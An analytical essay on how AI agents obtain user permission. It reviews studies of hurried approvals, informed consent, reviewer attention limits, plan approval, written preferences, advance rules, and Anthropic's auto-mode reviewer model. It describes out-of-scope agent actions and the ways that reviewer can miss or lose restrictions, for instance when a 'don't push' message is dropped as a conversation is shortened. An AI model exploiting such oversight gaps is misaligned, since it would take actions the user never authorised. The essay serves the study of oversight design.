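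Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same energy supply. Many bad approvals are like this. If a developer approves a script thinking it only runs tests, and it deletes her files, she has made a mistake by her own standards. But if she approves a slightly untidy push so she can go to bed, she may be more like Joe.

Defenders of the approach think it doesn't have to assume an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* bases the approach on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how she reasons. This avoids the dubious psychology of an inner agent, but the developer could make a user's attitudes fit together by discarding either of her conflicting answers.

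*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* classifies such theories by which of two principles they use to work out what is good for a person. The first is that what is good for her doesn't vary with context, and the second is consumer sovereignty, which gives authority to her own choices. A designer who adopts the first has to overrule one of the developer's answers, while adopting the second means accepting that the right answer changed between nine and ten.

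### Preferences made by the question

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic argue in *The Construction of Preference* that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, using whatever cues are available, rather than reporting preferences they already had. Their evidence includes preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down.

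Outside the laboratory, enrolment in a pension plan depends on more than which option is the default. In a lecture, Laibson (2010) gave these figures for workers at a typical American firm after a year in the job:

| How the firm handles enrolment in its pension plan | Workers enrolled |
|---|---|
| They have to sign up | 40% |
| They sign up by ticking one box | 50% |
| They have to choose yes or no | 70% |
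| The firm enrols them unless they object | 90% |

Laibson asked which of these showed the workers' normative preference, the one that reflects their real interests. If many workers formed a preference only in response to the procedure, there may be no answer.

Findings from Simon and colleagues (2008) suggest that people construct preferences for the decision at hand, and that these preferences don't constrain what they decide later. If that is true of approvals, the developer's "yes" tonight may leave no lasting preference for an agent to learn. The agent might still predict her answers well, because similar prompts at similar hours provide similar cues, but it would be predicting how she responds to the way it asks.

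The claim is most plausible for unfamiliar trade-offs, such as how many interruptions the developer would accept to avoid a small risk to a shared branch. It doesn't fit every preference, since she surely had a firm view about publishing her passwords before any agent asked her.

When a user has no settled preference, Bernheim and Rangel would "live with whatever ambiguity remains", and a full-information account may not settle which judgment should count. Beshears and colleagues want governments to withdraw when the evidence conflicts, which for an agent would mean leaving the decision to the user. Infante and colleagues allow what they call regularisation, which means tidying inconsistent data for use in a practical model without claiming to have found the person's true preferences. A designer could, for instance, have the agent follow the more cautious of two conflicting answers, because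 a delayed push is usually easier to fix than a bad one. That would be the designer's policy, and the user should be free to replace it. If the prompt helped create the user's answer, the designer also shares responsibility for that answer.

### Permission without a preference

An agent may be able to establish what a user has permitted even when nobody can say what she wants. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) draws a distinction in medical ethics that is useful here, between two meanings of informed consent. In the first, a person gives an autonomous authorisation, which means that she understands the proposal and intentionally permits it without being controlled by anyone else. In the second, her consent is effective because it satisfies an institution's rules, for instance by her signing the right form.

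Authorising something and giving legally effective consent to it can each occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, who is 19 and decides after careful thought to give her twin sister a kidney. Her state sets the age of consent for surgery at 21, so she has authorised the operation but her consent isn't legally effective. For the reverse case, they cite a North Carolina law under which a signed form can be valid even if the patient didn't understand it, as long as a reasonable person would have.

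A careless click is like that signed form. It permits the push under the product's rules. But Faden and Beauchamp distinguish authorising something from merely going along with it, as a child submits to a school principal's punishment. Someone who authorises an act knows she is giving another person the right to proceed and taking on some responsibility for the result. A developer who clicks a box to make it disappear is hardly authorising the push in this sense.

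There are still good reasons to let the click count as approval of the push described in the prompt. An agent can't read minds and needs a rule it can apply. A mistake about one push also usually does limited damage. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges the view that consent to clinical research is valid only when it is an autonomous authorisation, and proposes a model based on a fair transaction. Applied to agents, this model might allow a careless click to count if the prompt was clear and the agent asked fairly. An agent that repeats a refused request until the user is too tired to say no would have a much weaker claim to the user's consent.

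Neither reason extends to a general rule. Faden and Beauchamp note that people can authorise broadly or narrowly, and a developer answering a prompt about one push can authorise only that push. She never had the chance to understand or refuse a policy on pushes. An agent that treats her 18 approvals as a standing permission acts on an authorisation she didn't give in either sense. The approvals might be a good reason to propose the rule to her, but she would still have to accept it.

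Some actions may need no permission. Faden and Beauchamp think doctors should make many routine, low-risk decisions without asking for consent. An agent could likewise read ordinary project files without asking permission, because reading them is nearly harmless whether or not the developer has approved it 300 times.

She refused the push in the morning but approved it at night, and the approval replaces the refusal. If the agent asked fairly, it may push that code once.

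### Three users with conflicting records

Suppose a developer has read about the damage agents can do, keeps good backups, and decides that checking pushes to her own branch isn't worth her time. She approves them all unread. She has made a considered judgment about the whole policy, even though her record looks careless. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient can give informed consent to her doctor making all the decisions, and the developer can reasonably do the same with an agent. The charge of paternalism is strongest in this case, because a designer who kept prompting her for her own good would be overriding a decision she was entitled to make.

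A user may approve requests as a deliberate policy, having already considered the risks. An agent can't tell her from a careless user by her clicks, so it should give her a way to state the policy once. Her permission would cover the risks she had considered, but not pushes to a branch she shares with colleagues, because she can't accept losses on their behalf.

Another developer says in a survey that no agent should ever push without her review, then approves each push within two seconds. Bernheim and Rangel would discard those approvals if she gave them too quickly to have taken in the requests. But she gives up nothing by being strict in a survey, and she might be less strict with a deadline an hour away. Infante and colleagues would see no reason to call either attitude the real one.

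In the survey, the user rejected unreviewed pushes, and at work she approved pushes only one at a time. Her answers conflict about what she wants, but she didn't give standing permission in either setting. The agent therefore doesn't need to decide which attitude is real to know whether it may push without asking.

A third developer refused nearly every push in March and approves nearly every push in September. If she has watched the agent improve, her later answers are better informed and should replace the earlier ones. Averaging the two periods would give the agent a level of freedom she never favoured. But her record would look the same if she had stopped reading the pushes, so the agent needs some sign that she still catches bad ones.

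Her preferences might also depend on which arrangement she has. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes someone who would prefer to be unmarried if he married, and married if he stayed single. In the same way, a developer could miss the prompts when her agent works alone and resent them when they return. Her preferences would then provide no stable standard for choosing between the arrangements.

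Permissions are easier to track than preferences because a user can explicitly grant or withdraw them. If she allowed pushes in September and starts interrupting them in November, the permission still stands, but the agent has good reason to ask whether she wants to keep it.

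## Do other ways of asking work better?

If a user's approvals are weak evidence of what she wants, a designer can ask her in other ways. She could answer fewer prompts with more information in each, approve whole plans, write down her preferences, set rules before the agent starts, or let a model work out what her instructions allow. These methods differ in how much of her attention they take and how they handle requests nobody foresaw. It also matters whether the answers match her considered judgment, but researchers have seldom tried to measure this.

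### Better prompts take longer

The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved far fewer unsafe requests when the prompt explained the action's overall effect. But they typically took 33 seconds per decision instead of 16 and rated the work as more demanding. They also approved slightly fewer of the safe requests (86% instead of 92%). At that pace, the developer with 400 prompts would spend 3.7 hours on them instead of 1.8, and she may well stop reading them long before she finishes.

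A third group saw the same facts as a chronological log, without the summary of the effect. They approved 33% of the unsafe requests, compared with 24% for people who had the summary and 55% for people with a conventional prompt. Most of the improvement therefore came from the additional facts. The summary may also have helped, but the difference between 33% and 24% was small enough to be due to chance.

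### A limited budget of attention

If careful reading is expensive, an agent should save it for the requests that need it most. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches every dangerous request until she has reviewed *C* of them, then gets steadily worse. Her chance of catching a dangerous request when she has reached her ℓth review is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

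If *C* is 25, she catches half of the dangerous requests by her 50th review and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which ten are dangerous, and the dangerous ones come at random moments. The model then gives these averages:

| Actions the agent asks about | Dangerous ones she reviews | Dangerous ones she catches |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 40 chosen by a program that spots nine of the ten dangerous ones | 9 | 8.5 |
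| 40 chosen at random | 4 | 3.8 |

Asking this reviewer less often is safer here, but only if the program can tell which actions are dangerous. In Turan's own simulation of 125 mostly difficult coding actions, the best policy was to ask her about 64% of them. That policy let through 42% of the dangerous actions, compared with 57% when the agent asked about everything.

This is a model, not a study of people. Turan assumed the shape of the decline and says the result follows from that assumption. In the model, the reviewer also starts out perfect, but five in six of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session. If a user misses most dangerous requests from the start and gets no worse, asking her less often only removes chances to catch one.

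### Fewer, larger decisions

A user could check an agent's work at a few points in a task instead of approving each action. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised simulated agents that made planted mistakes while filling shopping carts, editing images and playing a cooking game. In some trials people checked only the finished task, and in others the agent also stopped at intermediate points, which a program had chosen to minimise the expected total time. The extra checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them.

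The time saved depended on where the mistake was. When people found one, they traced it to the first wrong step, and the agent redid everything from there. Suppose an agent goes wrong at step 2 of a 10-step task. With a single check at the end, it has to redo nine steps, but with a checkpoint after step 5, it redoes only four. If the agent goes wrong at step 9, it redoes two steps either way, and the checkpoint adds some time for the user. Zhou and colleagues found that checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when mistakes came early and by almost nothing when they came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when they came late.

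Zhou and colleagues compared a few checks with one, so their study doesn't show that someone who now approves every action would do better with fewer prompts. They also gave participants the goal of each task and measured how quickly the participants corrected mistakes. Participants could do that well without considering what they would want an agent to do for them. A checkpoint also comes after the actions it covers, which is too late to prevent an unwanted file deletion or email.

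According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent in Claude Code's plan mode normally can't edit the project until the user approves its plan. She can change the plan in a text editor or send it back for more planning. When approving it, she chooses whether to review each edit herself or let auto mode take over. Users turn down 39% of plans, though that doesn't show how carefully they read the rest.

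A plan shows related steps together. A user who reads that the agent will copy the raw invoice rows into a file and send the file to the auditor can see the problem, which they might miss if each step had its own prompt. But the agent writes the plan before it runs into difficulties. A plan to update some packages and push the result may not cover what happens if the tests fail, which is when an agent is likely to improvise.

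Carelessly approving a plan can also do more damage than carelessly approving one command, because a plan covers more actions. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab normally switches between permission modes, but when a plan is waiting for approval, it approves the plan. Neither Anthropic nor Zhou and colleagues planted a dangerous step in a plan to see how many people would catch it, so their work doesn't show whether users read plans better than prompts.

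### Preferences in the user's own words

A user can also describe what she wants once and let a model apply the description. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested this on smartphone permissions in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*. They asked people to write statements about what they were comfortable sharing, whom they trusted and how they weighed privacy against convenience. The 307 participants whose answers were kept took about eight minutes to write their statements, and then together made 14,682 decisions about whether well-known apps should have access to, for example, the camera or contacts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used each person's statement to decide on the same requests.

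The model matched people's decisions 66.5% of the time without their statements and 70.4% of the time with them. Including the statement raised agreement by as much as 55 percentage points for some people and lowered it by as much as 33 for others. Strong, simple statements worked best, such as one from a participant who granted everything an app asked for. Some of the people for whom the model did worst had made decisions that contradicted their statements, as the privacy paradox would suggest.

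When the model was given eight of a person's decisions as well, its agreement with the person's other decisions fell by about one percentage point. But 71 people had also written specific comments on the model's decisions, and adding those comments to the eight decisions raised agreement by 1.4 points. The model became more cautious in both cases.

A written statement can cover requests that its author never thought of, because the model can reason from it. But a statement of a few sentences leaves many requests unsettled. Groschupp and colleagues simulated a cautious system that allowed access only when the model was completely confident and referred doubtful cases to the user, much as ARIEL refers requests that earlier answers don't settle. The simulated system decided 64% of requests and never allowed anything that the person had refused, but in 30% of its decisions it refused access that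 the person had allowed.

The researchers calculated these figures by treating people's first answers as correct, but some may have been careless. They therefore showed each participant up to eight of the model's decisions, with its reasons, and asked whether the participant agreed. Of the 611 cases where participants had originally disagreed with the model, they now agreed with it in 49%, still disagreed in 42%, and were unsure in the rest.

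| Participant's first answer | Model's answer | Participant then sided with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Refuse | 60% |
| Allow once | Refuse | 65% |
| Refuse | Allow | 27% |

Perhaps about half of those first answers were mistakes that people corrected when they thought again, or perhaps people changed their answers because the explanation was fluent. Groschupp and colleagues say that they can't tell whether a decision was correct or the result of persuasion. Participants didn't just agree with whatever they read, or the three percentages would be about the same. But people may find a warning more persuasive than a reassurance, especially when refusing access has no downside for them.

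When people who had allowed access changed their minds and agreed with the model's refusal, about 60% of the reasons they chose concerned technical details or how the app worked. They may have learned something relevant that made their second answer better informed. But they would have given the same reasons if the model had its facts wrong.

An experiment could separate reflection from persuasion. One group would see their requests again without advice, a second would see the model's reasons, and a third would see equally polished reasons for the opposite answer. If the first group changed their minds nearly as often as the second, reflection would explain most of the 49%. If the third group followed its advice as readily as the second, persuasion would be the better explanation.

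*(De)Noise* (2024) provides some related evidence from an experiment in which people valued 30 apartments and then reviewed their own valuations. In one version of the review, they changed 29% of their valuations, and they were more likely to make changes when they had advice from a machine. The increase could be because the advice informed them or because it persuaded them. People evidently revise many of their answers when they see them again, and a study that asks for second opinions needs to allow for that.

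### Why rules set in advance let more through

Yan's experiment is evidence against using rules to remedy hurried approvals, although rules let the user decide before the agent starts, when no task is waiting. The experiment compared three systems, with 113 people supervising the same simulated day.

One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

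| System | People | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 34 | 60% | 18 |
| A model passes some actions to the user | 44 | 54% | 10 |
| The user sets rules in advance | 35 | 40% | 10.9 |

After adjustment, the people with rules blocked 20 percentage points less than those who approved every action, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32. Their gap from the second group was smaller and, after correction for multiple comparisons, could have been due to chance. Yan stopped assigning people at random partway through recruitment, but among those recruited before then, the gap between people with rules and those who approved every action was slightly larger, at 25 points.

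Most of the rules didn't decide anything. Of the 140 rules that people set, 114 were "ask", which only postponed the decision until the agent wanted to act. The 35 people faced 245 out-of-scope actions between them:

| Rule | Actions | Blocked | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Allow | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Ask | 199 | 66 | 133 |

The "never" and "allow" rules together blocked two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they covered, while people who saw a prompt blocked only a third. Suppose that they had been as strict at those prompts as the group that approved every action, who let 40% through. The share that went ahead would then have been

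(15 + 0.40 × 199) / 245 ≈ 39%

and the rules would have blocked 61%, about the same as approving every action. Nearly all of the shortfall therefore came from what people approved when the agent asked them, and very little from rules that were too generous.

Yan's data don't show why people who had chosen "ask" approved so much. Almost everyone approved an unrequested phone call to the airport, but even without that action, they approved 61% of the out-of-scope requests they saw, compared with 32% in the group that decided on every action by hand. The people who had chosen "ask" may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk. Leaving out the strictest people, who had chosen "never", explains only part of the gap.

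Choosing "ask" was often sensible. A rule about spending money had to cover both the airport ride the user had requested and a lounge pass she hadn't, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have suited both. Narrower rules might have helped, though not always. Every attempt to read private information that day was out of scope, so "never" would have blocked nothing the user had asked for. But people couldn't have known that in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

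Yan calls this a gap between preference and commitment. People who prefer to decide case by case can say so in a rule, but they then have to make each decision while the agent waits, which the rules were supposed to avoid. The rules also didn't bring outcomes closer to the preferences people had stated before the day began, and they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent setting them.

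Users may not notice when a system protects them less. Yan's participants reported high control over all three systems. In Li and colleagues' small test of ConLeash, the program that lets users choose how wide a permission should be, 16 people rated their understanding of what they had authorised at a median of 5 out of 5, compared with 4 for a conventional prompt. These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, which can differ from how well they actually understood.

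Yan suggests using past approvals to propose a rule, which the user then authorises by confirming it. If a user keeps approving messages to one colleague, for example, the agent could offer to send those without asking while still checking before messaging anyone else.

Claude Code has a command that drafts settings for auto mode, partly from the commands the agent has run in recent sessions. According to Anthropic, the user has to accept or discard the whole draft, and can edit individual entries only after accepting it. Accepting a long draft without reading it is the same mistake as approving a prompt without reading it, but it affects every later session.

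### Reading permission from the user's instructions

Auto mode avoids most questions by checking what the user has already said. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps.

The reviewing model reads the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something. The reviewer works out what an action would really do and checks it against a list of risky kinds of action. For most of these, it then considers whether the user specifically requested the action, and treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. If a user writes "can we fix this?", the reviewer treats it as a question, not an instruction.

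A general request doesn't authorise a dangerous way of carrying it out. The agent may overwrite a branch's history if the user says "force-push this branch", but not if she only says "clean up the repo". To approve a blocked action in a message, she has to name the details that make it dangerous, and her approval covers that one action unless she says it should last. If she writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until she lifts the ban, even if the agent thinks the reason for it has gone. But Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation, and the ban is then lost, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any ban that must hold.

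This takes almost none of the user's attention, and a typed instruction is probably better evidence than a click, since someone who types "force-push this branch" must at least have thought of force-pushing. It also concerns what she has authorised, so the agent doesn't have to predict what she would like.

However, the reviewer's only information about a user comes from what she has said and from her project's files. Unless they mention it, the reviewer can't take into account how much risk she would accept to finish by six, or that a colleague is about to demonstrate the shared branch to a customer. Where she has said nothing, Anthropic's default rules apply, and these can change without any change in what she wants. For example, the defaults once blocked pushes directly to a project's main branch. They now allow pushes to any of the project's branches if the contents pass other checks,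 except branches whose names suggest that a push would publish something.

Under the current defaults, the agent of the developer with 400 prompts could push to the shared branch without asking her. She can prevent this with an "ask" rule for pushes, which Anthropic treats as her stated wish to see a prompt, but she would then be answering prompts at the end of a long day again.

The reviewer can also misjudge how much an instruction permits, as it did in most of the misses Anthropic examined. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Yan reports that auto mode missed some actions that went too far.

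### What researchers have measured

| Method | Attention it takes | Requests nobody foresaw | What researchers compared the results with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that explain consequences | About 33 seconds per request | The user judges each one | Limits written into the scenarios |
| Checkpoints within a task | A few longer reviews | The user sees them after they have happened | Time taken and which design people liked |
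| Approval of a plan | One long review | The plan may not mention them | Nothing beyond the rejection rate |
| A written statement | About eight minutes at the start | A model reasons from the statement | People's own answers, before and after they read the model's reasons |
| Rules set in advance | Four choices, then 11 prompts instead of 18 | A broad category may cover them, often with "ask" | The limits of the task, and people's earlier answers |
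| Reading the user's instructions | Little beyond writing them | Default rules decide | Actions that someone had labelled harmful or excessive |

Groschupp and colleagues came closest to measuring considered judgment because they asked people to reconsider. However, they offered advice at the same time. The other comparisons show whether a method enforces limits, saves time or pleases its users. A method could do well on all three and still leave a user with permissions she would reject if she thought about them.

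### Showing a user her old approvals again

A designer could measure this more directly by showing a rested user a random sample of her past approvals and asking what she would answer now. Nobody appears to have tested this method on approvals of agents' actions.

Suppose the developer looks at 20 of her 388 approvals one quiet morning. Each comes with the original prompt and a clear account of what the action would do, but without her earlier answer or any sign of how things turned out. She reverses four of them, or 20%. A sample of 20 can't give a precise rate. With *p* = 0.2, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the 95% range as

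(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 8% to 42%

In her whole record, that would be between 31 and 161 approvals that she no longer stands by. Once 13 approvals are mistakes, always approving matches her record better than predicting what she really wants. If the approvals she no longer stands by were mistakes when she gave them, even the lower figure is far above 13, and twenty questions would be enough to show that agreement with her record was the wrong target.

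A random sample of 20 approvals wouldn't show whether the agent may push, because only 18 of her approvals were for pushes and the sample would contain about one of them. Showing her all 18 would make more sense, and would take ten minutes at the pace of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers. To estimate a reversal rate near 20% to within five percentage points in a much longer record, she would have to reconsider about 250 approvals, which would take more than two hours.

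A reversal doesn't prove that she was inattentive the first time. People also change their answers because a choice was close or because they have learned something since, and the apartment valuations suggest that they do so often. The sample should therefore include approvals from early in the day. If she reversed 10% of her early approvals and 30% of her late ones, the difference would suggest that she was less attentive late in the day, provided the requests were similar. The sample should also include some refusals, since she may have refused some requests by reflex.

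She may also be stricter when her answer has no consequences. On a quiet morning, she can refuse a push she approved before a deadline without any risk of missing it, so her refusal doesn't show that she was wrong to accept the risk at the time. The designer could reduce this problem by reminding her of the deadline, although she would only be imagining it.

Groschupp and colleagues came closest to testing this. They asked participants with Android phones which permissions they had actually granted. In 472 cases, a participant had granted an app a permission and had also decided in the study whether that app should have it. Participants allowed 77% of these again and refused 23%. The researchers took this as evidence that answers in the study resembled real decisions, but the 23% can also serve as a rough estimate of how often people would reverse an approval. Participants refused 36% of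 the camera permissions they had granted, but only about 13% of those for photos or the calendar.

The study didn't record when or how carefully participants had granted these permissions. It showed them only the name of the app and the permission, so someone who had let an app use the camera for a good reason might refuse when that reason wasn't shown. The 23% therefore includes refusals caused by missing context as well as changes of mind, and it can't be compared directly with how often a developer reverses her approvals when she sees the original prompts.

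Designers probably can't rely on users to start such a review. Wijesekera and colleagues proposed a panel where phone users could inspect and correct automated permission decisions. But *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* (2021), which studied the page where Google shows people their logged activity, found that only 37% of participants said they planned to return to review or delete anything, and fewer may have done so. The agent would have to bring the sample to the user when she wasn't busy, and reviewing 20 requests would take her about 11 minutes.
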